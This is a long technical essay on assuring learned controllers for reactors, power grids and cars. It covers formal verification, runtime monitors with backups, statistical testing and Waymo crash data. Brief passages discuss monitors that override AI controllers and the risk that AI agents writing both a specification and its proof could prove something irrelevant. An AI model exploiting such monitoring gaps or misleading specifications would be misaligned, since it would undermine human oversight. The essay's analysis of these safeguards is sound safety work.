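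Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) recommends starting with uses that pose little direct risk, such as predicting when equipment needs maintenance, and leaving safety-critical uses until last. In its timeline, more complex and critical systems are expected to become justifiable in a phase lasting three to ten years, and the industry is now early in the first phase. These are a consultant's recommendations, not the regulator's policy.

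One intermediate step on the route map is a learned controller that can shut down the reactor, with a conventional system or an operator as backup. If either system can shut down the reactor alone, the learned controller can add shutdowns but can't block one that the conventional system triggers. It might detect some faults that fixed limits miss, and its mistakes would mostly be unnecessary shutdowns. If a shutdown required signals from both systems, an error in the learned controller could prevent a necessary one.

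Even the safer arrangement would need a very reliable network. A controller that decides once a second makes about 31.5 million decisions a year. If one in a million wrongly triggered a shutdown, and these mistakes were independent, the plant would stop about 32 times a year. Adelard notes that false shutdowns would cause outages, so the learned controller would need some assurance of reliability even with a backup. CNSC, ONR and NRC warn against AI that puts extra demands on the protection system. In their example, an AI system wrongly cuts back turbine maintenance, causing more turbine failures and therefore more reactor shutdowns.

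The UK regulator's draft principles of July 2026 cover "programmable safety systems", a term chosen to include programmable logic chips as well as software (ONR, 2026). They call for good production, independent assessment and, if one system's reliability can't be demonstrated, a second system based on different technology. These are essentially the lessons of Sizewell B. The consultation closed on 18 September, and the regulator plans to publish the final version by the end of 2026.

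The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) said in November 2026 that its existing rules are generally sufficient for AI, though some areas need clarification. (It now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order in September.) This conclusion comes from a review, published in October 2024, of its regulations and more than 500 guides. It does not amount to approval of a learned shutdown system. The gaps the NRC listed include software for critical applications and "implied manual actions", where the guidance assumes that a person will act. According to Nuclear Engineering International, any AI used in a safety system would need full testing before the plant operates.

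Regulators' practical work on AI has mostly not dealt with the shutdown function. The American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* describes an international exercise, reported in April 2026, in which regulators and companies examined a mock safety case for AI that detects anomalies in live plant data. At the NRC's September 2026 workshop, officials focused on using AI in their own office work, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. Their examples of success were inspectors spending less time on administration and reviewers finding information faster.

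## What mathematical proof can guarantee

Shutting down a reactor takes one switch, in which the control rods drop and stay down. Many other controllers have to switch back and forth between modes, and the switching itself can make a system unstable even if every mode is stable. Engineers who check the modes one at a time will miss this instability. Tests may miss it too, because they cover only some of the possible switching sequences, while a proof can cover every sequence that the model allows.

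### Two stable modes that are unstable together

Suppose x and y measure how far a system is from rest, such as the errors in a generator's angle and speed. The controller can choose between two modes, in which x and y change at these rates:

mode 1: x′ = −0.1x + y and y′ = −10x − 0.1y

mode 2: x′ = −0.1x + 10y and y′ = −x − 0.1y

In the matrix notation that control theorists use, the modes are A₁ = [[−0.1, 1], [−10, −0.1]] and A₂ = [[−0.1, 10], [−1, −0.1]].

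If the controller stays in either mode, the system circles the rest point about once every two seconds and gets 18% closer with each turn. Its path is an oval about 3.16 times as long as it is wide, with its long axis vertical in mode 1 and horizontal in mode 2.

Suppose the controller uses mode 1 when x and y have opposite signs and mode 2 when they have the same sign. Starting from x = 1, the system moves in mode 1 a quarter of the way round the tall oval, from its narrow side to its far end. The oval's shape increases the distance from rest by a factor of 3.16, and damping reduces it by about 5%. The controller then switches to mode 2 at the narrowest part of the wide oval, and the distance grows again in the same way.

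| Time (seconds) | x | y | Distance from rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −3.01 | 3.01 |
| 0.99 | −9.05 | 0 | 9.05 |
| 1.49 | 0 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
| 1.99 | 82.0 | 0 | 82.0 |

With the opposite rule, the distance would fall below 1% of its starting value in the same two seconds. Both cases use the same modes and differ only in the timing of the switches.

One safe rule is to make the controller wait before it switches again. A stay of t seconds in either mode changes the distance by a factor of at most

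√10 × e^(−0.1t)

The factor √10 is the most that the oval's shape can increase the distance, and the other factor is the damping. Their product falls below 1 when t is greater than ln(10)/0.2, or just over 11.5 seconds. If every stay lasts at least 12 seconds, each one reduces the distance by at least 4.7%, so the system settles whichever modes the controller chooses. The limit can't be much lower, because a controller that switches every 11.42 seconds, always as the system crosses an axis, makes the distance grow by about 1% per stay.

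An emergency may not allow such waits. The Iberian collapse lasted 33 seconds, enough for only two complete stays. A controller that made a wrong switch could not correct it for 11.5 seconds. Switching sooner might work, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it. Three short stays could multiply the distance by up to 32, and damping would take about 35 seconds to undo that.

### Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability

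A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. It is zero when the system is at rest and positive otherwise. If it falls along every possible motion, the system must settle, so there is no need to simulate the motions one by one.

For mode 1, the function V = 10x² + y² works because V′ = −0.2V. In mode 2, V′ = −0.2V + 198xy. The extra term is positive when x and y have the same sign, which is exactly when the bad rule selects mode 2. A single function that decreased in both modes would prove that every switching sequence is safe, but no such function exists here because the table shows an unsafe sequence. If the damping were 5 instead of 0.1, x² + y² would decrease in both modes, so any switching sequence would be safe.

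The amount of computation depends on how complicated the function has to be. A function built from squares and products of the variables, like V, has 3 coefficients for two variables, 78 for 12 and about 500,000 for a thousand. Nonlinear systems often need more coefficients. A polynomial of degree four can have 1,820 for 12 variables and 4.6 million for 100.

A system can also settle too late, after its voltage has destroyed equipment. Barrier functions address this by proving that the system never enters an unsafe state. As Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, the function must be at or below some level in every starting state and above that level in every unsafe state. If the function never rises as the system moves, the system can't reach an unsafe state from any of the starting states.

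Take a car heading for a wall at speed v and distance d, with brakes that slow it at a rate a. It needs v²/2a to stop, so a suitable function is

B = v²/2a − d

Under full braking, B stays constant because each foot the car travels shortens both its stopping distance and its distance to the wall by a foot. If B is zero or less when the braking starts, the car never hits the wall.

Engineers can search for barrier functions without dividing the states into a grid, but the number of coefficients grows as it does for Lyapunov functions. Some versions allow the function to rise briefly, as long as it is no higher after a set number of steps, which makes a suitable one easier to find. For systems with random disturbances, a barrier function can give an upper limit on the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Samari and colleagues warn that a failed search generally proves nothing, since the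 system may still be safe.

Reachability analysis instead calculates all the states the system could reach from a given set of starting states. If none of them is unsafe, the system is safe for the period the calculation covers, which is often short. One method divides the states into cells and works out which cells the system could move to from each one. With 100 cells per variable, two variables require 10,000 cells, six require a trillion and 12 require 10²⁴.

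Other tools track a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every reachable state. This takes much less computation, but the box also contains states that the system can't reach, and the excess builds up. If a square of states turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is 1.41 times as wide. After eight such steps, the box is 16 times as wide as the original square, although the true set of states is back where it started. The analysis may then fail to rule out a collision that could never happen.

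### How to verify a neural network

In the most common kind of neural network, each neuron adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. Verification tools calculate limits on each neuron's output, layer by layer, for a range of inputs at once.

Suppose a tiny neural network controls load shedding based on a voltage error x between −1 and 1. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and each outputs zero otherwise. The network's score is 1.5 minus the sum of the two outputs, and the controller sheds load if the score is negative. Engineers want to prove that the controller never sheds load for any x in this range.

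Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. Taken separately, these limits allow a score as low as −0.5, so they don't prove the property. But the two neurons can't both output 1, because x can't be positive and negative at once. A tool can account for this by checking positive and negative values of x separately, which gives a minimum score of 0.5 in both cases.

A verifier can also bound each neuron with a straight line. The outputs are at most (1 + x)/2 and (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so the score is at least 0.5 without any splitting. The most successful tools use straight-line bounds first and split the problem only where the bounds are too loose. Splitting can double the number of cases with every neuron, so 300 neurons could produce 10⁹⁰ cases, and no known method is fast for every network.

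An annual competition measures what the tools can do in practice. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of 13 tools, up from seven in 2025. The table gives some results for the winner, α,β-CROWN. A network's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Task | Parameters | Questions | Proved true | Proved false |
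|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Predicting good settings for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Advising aircraft to turn | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Barrier-type certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Stability of a simplified drone | 275 | 80 | 68 | 12 |

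The photograph network was also the largest in the 2025 competition (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports calculating output limits for a network of the same design with 13.6 million neurons. Such limits aren't always tight enough to prove anything useful.

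The figure of 138 million parameters overstates what verification could do for a grid controller, because each of the 18 proofs covers only small changes to the pixels of one photograph. A controller needs a proof for every state it might face. The certificates in the table come closer to that, but they cover systems with only two to six variables. The power-grid proofs show that, for demand close to a known case, the network's predictions don't break limits on voltage, line flow and generation by more than a set tolerance. They don't cover a developing emergency.

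Verification tools also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples for the tool that finished fourth in a competition, and one for the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, even though its developers had an AI model write it in two months. In the long term, the organisers want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

A network that controls a machine is harder to verify than one that classifies a picture, because each output changes the next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 test problems of this kind. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration ten times a second. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and verification tools must determine whether the controlled car keeps a safe distance for the next five seconds. The test covers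 only 50 decisions by a very small network, from a narrow range of starting speeds.

A tool that analyses the network and the car's motion separately loses information about how they depend on each other, as the separate limits did for the two neurons. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, combine the two into one long calculation and report significant improvements over earlier tools. But they consider scale the central obstacle, since existing tools can't handle the networks and nonlinear motion of real autonomous systems.

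### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance, the monitor-and-backup approach behind Auto GCAS, lets engineers avoid proving much about a complex controller. In the version known as the Simplex architecture, the monitor repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the complex controller's next action. The action goes ahead if it could, and otherwise the backup takes over completely.

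Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still in an allowed state, but it isn't safe because it can't stop in time. The monitor has to act at the edge of the safe states, well before the edge of the allowed ones.

Suppose the brakes can slow the car by 25 feet per second every second. The car then needs 430 feet to stop from 100 miles per hour. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 15 feet between checks, so the monitor must start braking with 445 feet left, or slightly earlier if the car might be accelerating.

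| Part of the system | What engineers must prove |
|---|---|
| Complex controller | Nothing about its choices, only that the monitor can override it |
| Monitor | It switches early enough, allowing for delays and sensor errors |
| Backup | It keeps the system safe from every state in which it might take over, within the real limits of the equipment |
| Handing back control | Repeated switching can't make the system unstable |

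The proof therefore doesn't get harder if the main controller grows from a thousand parameters to a billion, and engineers don't have to repeat it after each update. But Hobbs and colleagues think engineers using runtime assurance still need some confidence in the main controller. A poor controller would keep triggering the backup, so the car would be safe but make little progress.

The last row of the table matters because the monitor is itself a switching controller. In the two-mode example, either mode would be a good backup for the other, but a monitor with the wrong switching rule would still drive the system away from rest. A gentler design changes the proposed action only as much as safety requires, for example by easing off the accelerator before full braking becomes necessary.

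Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend a Simplex layer for vehicles, drones and robots that use large AI models. They think verifying such models directly scales very poorly, and that it is often unclear what the proof should establish. Instead, they would have the AI model describe the scene in explicit terms, such as objects and distances, which conventional software can check.

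### When there is no safe state to fall back to

A car's backup controller can simply stop the car, because a stopped car is usually safe. An aircraft can't stop in the air, so its backup might circle until someone takes over. A reactor's backup has to do more than drop the control rods, because the reactor still needs cooling afterward. A power grid is harder still, because opening every breaker would protect the equipment but cause a blackout.

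A system's viability kernel is the largest set of states from which some sequence of actions could keep it safe indefinitely. If an emergency pushes the system outside this set, no backup controller can keep it safe indefinitely, however fast it acts. On a power grid, the set can also shrink suddenly when a line or power station fails.

Engineers could respond by keeping the grid further inside the safe region, with more spare generation and voltage control ready at all times. That would make it easier to prove the backup safe, but it would cost money, whereas Dalrymple hopes AI will save money by reducing spare capacity. A better model might make the proof somewhat easier and still save some money by showing where the present margin is larger than necessary.

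If a backup can't keep everyone connected, engineers might still prove a weaker guarantee, such as that it never disconnects more than a tenth of demand. Someone would then have to decide whether that failure is acceptable and which customers should lose power.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme set out to make AI systems produce such guarantees themselves. Its founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), describes a planned platform that would store mathematical models and specifications and check proofs about them.

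For a grid controller, the world model would describe how voltages, power flows and demand can change, including the uncertainty in each. The specification would state a requirement, such as a maximum probability that a voltage leaves its safe range. An AI system would look for a certificate, such as a barrier function, and a small, trusted proof checker would confirm that it is valid. A runtime monitor would compare measurements with the world model and warn if they stopped matching.

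Nobody would have to trust the AI system that found the certificate, because checking a certificate is usually much easier than finding it. Finding V = 10x² + y² for mode 1 takes some insight, but confirming that it works takes only a few lines of algebra. The programme also allows for a main controller with a runtime monitor and a backup, with one proof covering all three.

In late 2025 ARIA cancelled its plan to fund a dedicated team to develop specialised AI for this work, shortly before applications closed, and moved the £18 million into tools. Dalrymple explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had advanced faster than expected and would probably soon have the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA later dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. Nora Ammann took over as director, and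 Dalrymple became technical adviser.

In the revised *Safeguarded AI* thesis of May 2026, Ammann argues that AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it. The original programme also aimed to build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and wants to make society more resilient instead. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, while the existing projects on physical systems run to their scheduled end. Energy grids remain a possible application, but the programme finishes at the end of 2027.

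The change makes sense for the tools, since general models were about to gain the specialised abilities the programme would have paid for. It helps the case for AI in grid control rooms less, because the programme no longer plans the large round of physical demonstrations that might have tested it. Success in cybersecurity would be only partial evidence, because a program's code already describes fairly exactly what the program does. Ammann points to an earlier American project, HACMS, in which verified software withstood sustained attacks, including on a crewed helicopter. But nobody has an equally exact description of a national grid with millions of customers and rooftop solar panels. Samari and colleagues note that accurate models of complex systems are often unavailable, and that existing models tend to be either too simple or too complicated to use.

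Scale is another serious problem. Ammann accepts that an ordinary proof of a neural network's ability to keep a power grid stable may be infeasible, and sees learned certificates as a promising alternative. The certificates in the 2026 competition covered at most six variables, whereas a grid has thousands. AI can speed up the search for a certificate, but the checker still has to confirm that it holds for every state. The programme aims to address this by proving properties of parts of a system and combining the results. That might work for a grid if engineers can put firm limits on how much each region disturbs its neighbours.

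A proof checker also can't verify that the specification is the right one. If AI agents write the model of the system and the specification as well as the proof, they could prove something true but irrelevant. Ammann recognises this and wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. The thesis also leaves open how reliable and steerable AI models will remain, possibly through 2030. The checker protects against false proofs from an unreliable AI model, but people still have to catch a misleading specification.

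### What happens when an assumption fails

Each of these proofs guarantees that the system meets its requirement if certain assumptions hold. For a grid controller, the assumptions might be that voltages start within certain ranges, that no more than one large power station fails, and that measurements arrive within a tenth of a second. The requirement might be that every voltage stays inside the safe envelope for ten minutes. If two large power stations fail, the proof is still correct but gives no information about what will happen.

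If the damping in the two-mode example falls by half, from 0.1 to 0.05, the necessary wait between switches doubles to 23 seconds. A controller that switches every 12.42 seconds would still meet its 12-second rule, but the distance from rest could grow by 70% with each stay in a mode. Damping does change on power grids, as it did in Spain on the day of the blackout.

The car's guarantee depends on how quickly it can brake. On an icy road that reduces braking to 10 feet per second every second, the car needs 1,076 feet to stop. If the monitor still takes over 445 feet from the wall, the car hits the wall at about 77 miles per hour. Engineers could assume that the road is always icy, but then the monitor would take over at about 1,090 feet even on a dry road. A proof that covers more conditions often leads to more false activations, because the controller must prepare for the worst of those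 conditions.

Guarantees derived directly from measurements instead of a model still depend on assumptions. Some of the data-based methods that Samari and colleagues review assume that future cases resemble the sampled ones, and others assume that the system's behaviour changes only gradually between measured states. A breaker that opens unexpectedly can violate both assumptions.

Runtime monitoring can detect some false assumptions. Zheng and colleagues want each learned component to come with a statement of the conditions it needs, and to report when those conditions no longer hold. A warning helps only if it comes early enough and the backup doesn't depend on the same false assumption. Detecting the ice at 445 feet would be too late for the car, but a light test of the brakes half a mile earlier would leave enough room to stop. In Spain, a monitor that detected the overvoltage would also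 have needed a backup other than load shedding, which tends to push the voltage higher.

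## How much testing would show that a controller beats people

A proof covers every case in its model, but the real system may not match the model. Tests on real equipment can reveal problems the model left out, such as a slow sensor or an icy road, but only in the cases tested. The number of cases needed to show that a controller beats people depends mainly on how often people fail in the same emergencies.

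### The 3/n rule

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction p of emergencies, and one emergency has no effect on the next. The chance that it handles n emergencies without a failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

A long faultless run would be surprising if p were high. Engineers commonly rule out any value of p that would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−np) equal to 0.05 gives np = 3.00, so they can say with 95% confidence that

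p < 3/n

If a controller handles 300 emergencies without failing (slightly more than the 2014 FLISR study covered), its failure rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 emergencies without a failure.

The requirement grows if the controller fails during the test:

| Failures during the test | Upper limit on p | Trials to show under 1 in 100 | Trials to show under 1 in 10,000 |
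|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 780 | 78,000 |

A controller's advantage over people is easiest to show on tasks that people do badly. If crews fail in one emergency out of ten, 30 faultless trials are enough, but if they fail in only one out of 10,000, the controller needs 30,000 to show that it matches them. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the example of robotic surgery, where human error is common enough that even a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk.

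The human failure rate is uncertain too. If people failed in 3 of 30 recorded emergencies, their true rate could be from about 2% to 27%. Testers would need about 150 faultless trials, not 30, to be confident that a controller beats the low end of that range.

### Failure rates too low to test

Some safety requirements are far stricter than 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini quote a limit for airliners of one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA calculated how long it would take to test a flight computer against a similar limit, a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A computer that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, engineers would wait about 114 years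 for the first failure.

Fixing errors as they appear does not shorten the testing by much, because the common errors show up early, leaving the rare ones. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures. By the 130th failure, testers had done almost 12 times as much testing, but the estimate had risen less than fourfold. Each repair can also introduce a new error, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. This is an even bigger problem for learned controllers, because retraining a network can change its decisions in cases it used to handle correctly.

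Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no previous opinion, a system that has run for t hours without a failure has a t/(t + s) chance of getting through another s hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of lasting another 1,000 is therefore only 50%.

These arguments apply most strongly to controllers that make decisions continuously. A flight computer handles ten or more inputs a second, but an emergency controller may have to act only once a month. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testing would take for systems that receive inputs at different rates, assuming the same one-in-a-billion target and a tenth of a second per test.

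| Inputs in normal use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 32 years |
| 1 per day | 1.3 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They warn that the shorter times are optimistic, because systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and someone has to check every answer. A less extreme target is still feasible for an emergency controller. If each simulated emergency lasts a minute, 30,000 of them take 500 hours on one computer, or five hours on 100. With that many trials, it matters more whether the simulated emergencies resemble real ones than how many are run.

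### Prior evidence and staged release

Engineers usually have some opinion of a controller before they test it. They may know that the same team has built ten good controllers by the same method. After n good controllers, Littlewood and Strigini's formula puts the chance that the next one is good at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 11 in 12 for the eleventh. The remaining 1-in-12 chance of a bad controller is far too high for a reactor. The formula also assumes that the new controller is like the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two programs are.

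Expert judgement has a similar limit. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study how to turn an expert's confidence into a cautious claim. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 emergencies. In the worst case, the controller always fails if the engineer is wrong, so the overall chance of failure in an emergency could be just over 1%. The engineer's doubt contributes about 100 times as much to that figure as the claimed failure rate does. More analysis or testing would have to reduce the doubt before anyone could rely much on the claim of 1 in 10,000.

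Littlewood and Strigini accept that good development, past experience and a long test together give more confidence than any one alone, but they don't think the gain is dramatic. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level but also states that ultra-high reliability is hard to show that way.

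A company can also release the controller in stages, starting with a few substations or streets and expanding after each period without failures. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough estimate of the risk. If the company doubles the controller's total exposure after a failure-free start, and has no other evidence, it should expect a 50% chance of at least one failure in the new stage. If it increases the exposure by only 10%, the chance falls to about 9%. Small steps also limit the damage, because fewer customers or passengers depend on the controller if it fails.

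Staged release works well for problems that occur every week. An emergency that happens once in 20 years has about a 5% chance of occurring in a one-year trial, so engineers have to create it on a test site or in a simulator.

### What a simulation has to include

No number of simulated runs can make up for a kind of emergency that the simulator leaves out. Suppose the missing kind makes up 1% of real emergencies, and the controller fails in half of those cases. The controller will then fail in at least 1 in 200 real emergencies, even if it has completed a million simulated runs without a failure.

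Before anyone relies on its results, the simulator should reproduce real events that its builders did not use to tune it. The static models of the Iberian blackout would fail that test, because they reproduce only a fraction of the voltage rise. The simulator also needs enough rare events, which engineers can over-represent before reweighting the results, as they did for ACAS X.

Tests should include sensor readings that are wrong but plausible, as well as missing and late ones. A controller trained on the misleading valve light at Three Mile Island would probably have made the same mistake as the crew. A simulator that always supplied good maps would not have revealed the F-35's problem with bad map tiles.

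Tests also need to include failures that occur together. A system with 50 parts that can fail has 50 single failures, 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. If each run takes a minute, engineers can test all of these, but they can't test every group of ten because there are about 10 billion. They have to choose the larger groups by looking for shared causes, such as a common power supply or software update.

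Someone other than the developers should hold back a set of emergencies for the final test. A controller that fails in 1 of every 100 emergencies on average has about a 5% chance of passing 300 trials without a failure. If the developers submit 20 different versions that are all equally bad, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Once the developers have retrained the controller on a failure from the held-back set, that set is no longer a fair test, and the examiners need new emergencies.

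### When a controller should act

A single failure rate doesn't distinguish missed activations from false ones. Whether a controller should act on a warning depends on how likely the danger is to be real and how bad each mistake would be.

Let p be the probability that the danger is real. If the controller acts, it risks a false activation, with an expected loss of (1 − p) × L_false. If it does nothing, it risks a missed activation, with an expected loss of p × L_miss. Acting is better when p × L_miss is larger than (1 − p) × L_false, which means

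p > L_false / (L_false + L_miss)

If a missed activation does 49 times as much harm as a false one, the controller should act whenever the chance of real danger is above 2%. This rule minimises the total harm even though as many as 49 of every 50 interventions could be unnecessary. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%.

The rule needs a realistic value for p, which can be very low even when the sensor is accurate. Suppose a car's sensor detects 99% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. If only one situation in 10,000 is dangerous, about 99 out of 100 alarms are false. After an alarm, p is therefore only about 1%, which is below the 2% threshold, so the car should wait for more evidence if it has time.

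*Safety in Semi-autonomous Multi-vehicle Systems* (Verma and Del Vecchio, 2011) describes an experiment with scale-model cars that shows how waiting for evidence can help. Volunteers used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a model car around a track that shared a stretch with an automatic car's track. The automatic controller calculated its "capture set", the combinations of positions and speeds from which it could no longer guarantee avoiding a collision, and intervened just before the cars entered this set.

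The size of the set depended on what the human driver was going to do. At first the controller had to allow for both braking and acceleration. After watching the human-driven car for at least two seconds, it could usually rule out one of them, which made the set much smaller and let the controller intervene in fewer situations. It identified the driver's choice correctly every time it reached a decision.

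Verma and Del Vecchio told eight drivers to accelerate or brake at a marked point to force a collision. The controller intervened 97 times in about 58 minutes of driving. It kept the cars out of the capture set in 94 cases, a reported success rate of 96.9%. Only one of the other three ended in a collision. Communication delays were the main cause of the failures, because they left the controller using old positions.

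One collision in 97 interventions is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 5%, according to the table above. The experiment also gives no human baseline, because the drivers were trying to cause collisions.

In *Domitilla del Vecchio on hybrid control for autonomous vehicles*, Muehlhauser suggests that the success rate would need to be much higher on real roads. Del Vecchio disagrees where human drivers are involved. Carmakers often accept a small percentage of collisions so that the system overrides drivers less often. In the formula, they assign a substantial loss to false activations, which raises the threshold. This choice is defensible if frequent interventions would lead drivers to distrust the system or switch it off, but people other than the carmaker also bear the loss from the collisions it accepts.

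Del Vecchio adds that 100% safety is probably unattainable when the controller has to predict a person. The experiment's model of drivers excluded behaviour more than three standard deviations from the average. If driving behaviour followed a normal distribution, about 1 case in 370 would fall outside the model.

### Building a human baseline for driving

Researchers have three main ways to compare a car's controller with people. They can put a model driver in the same simulated emergency, compare cars with and without the controller, or compare crash rates per mile.

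UN Regulation 157 uses models of a "competent and careful" human driver to set the minimum standard for automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane on motorways. The automated car must avoid any crash that the model driver could have avoided, but it only has to make other crashes less severe.

One of the regulation's models covers a slower car cutting in. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches full braking of 0.774 g after a further 0.6 seconds. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres to avoid hitting it. The automated car must therefore avoid a crash if the gap is 25 metres, but is not required to if the gap is 15 metres.

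The main objection is that this driver may not be careful enough. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* tested two of the regulation's models on 38 near-crashes recorded in ordinary American traffic. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had not. A controller could match that model and still be worse than people. However, near-crashes are by definition cases in which the real driver avoided a crash. A fair sample would also include crashes, some of which the model might have avoided. Other researchers object that a model driver that either does nothing or brakes fully leaves out defensive driving, such as easing off the accelerator when a car in the next lane starts to drift.

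Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its software with a more demanding model, a driver who is never drunk, tired or distracted and is always watching the conflict. In 2022 Waymo simulated real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, putting each in the position of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. The model driver prevented 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software prevented 75%. This is close to the comparison needed to support automatic controllers, because both faced the same emergencies. But the set of crashes was small, and Waymo developed both the software and the model driver and ran the test itself.

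Automatic emergency braking has much more evidence from real roads. In January 2025 a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, run by the non-profit MITRE, reported results from millions of police-recorded crashes. With the system, crashes in which the equipped car hit the one in front fell by 46% for models from 2015–2017 and by 52% for those from 2021–2023. The study compared drivers with automatic braking to drivers without it, so it shows the value of a backup rather than of replacing the driver. People who buy cars with more safety equipment may also drive differently, and crash reports don't include the times the car braked unnecessarily without crashing.

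Waymo publishes crash rates for the 271.3 million miles its cars had driven with nobody in the driver's seat up to June 2026. It compares them with the rates of police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same cities, and adjusts for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
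| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on roughly 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, a difference far too large to be luck. The effect is also large compared with the adjustments. Waymo raises the human injury figure because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, but without that correction the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%.

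The evidence is much weaker on deaths alone. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. Under the 3/n rule, showing a lower rate would take 250 million miles without a death, so Waymo's total would be barely enough even if there had been no deaths. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also question how far results from pre-mapped urban roads apply elsewhere. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it is easier to beat than the attentive driver in Waymo's simulations.

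Crash rates per mile also don't measure performance in an emergency, because

crashes per mile = emergencies per mile × crashes per emergency.

A controller can be much safer than a person overall but worse at handling emergencies, if it gets into fewer of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person gets into 40 emergencies per million miles and crashes in 10% of them, or 4 crashes. A more cautious controller might get into only 5 emergencies and crash in 14% of them, or 0.7 crashes. Waymo's figures by type of crash are consistent with caution playing a part, but they can't separate its effect from that of better emergency handling. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while rear-end crashes fell by only 48%, perhaps because a car can do little about being hit from behind.

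The total matters to a passenger choosing a taxi, but a grid operator considering a controller that acts only after a fault needs to know what share of faults it handles correctly. A low rate of emergencies in ordinary running doesn't help the operator judge such a controller.

### When a whole fleet fails at once

The 3/n rule assumes that trials are independent, but many copies of one controller can fail for the same reason at the same time. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 stalls on average once in 1,000 days. If the stalls are independent, about one car stalls each day and a tow truck can deal with it. If the stalls all have the same cause, the average per car is the same, but no car stalls for years and then all 1,000 stall together.

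Testing for the shared failure also takes much longer, because a day's driving by 1,000 cars is 1,000 trials of the individual car but only one trial of the fleet. Showing that a fleet-wide stall happens less than once in 1,000 days would take 3,000 days, or more than eight years.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights or in traffic lanes. SFCTA, the city's transport authority, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, based on the company's data. One car could stop several times, so the number of cars was probably smaller than either figure.

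According to the SFCTA, at least 63 cars had to be retrieved by hand. At least three directly hindered emergency services, and one of those delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

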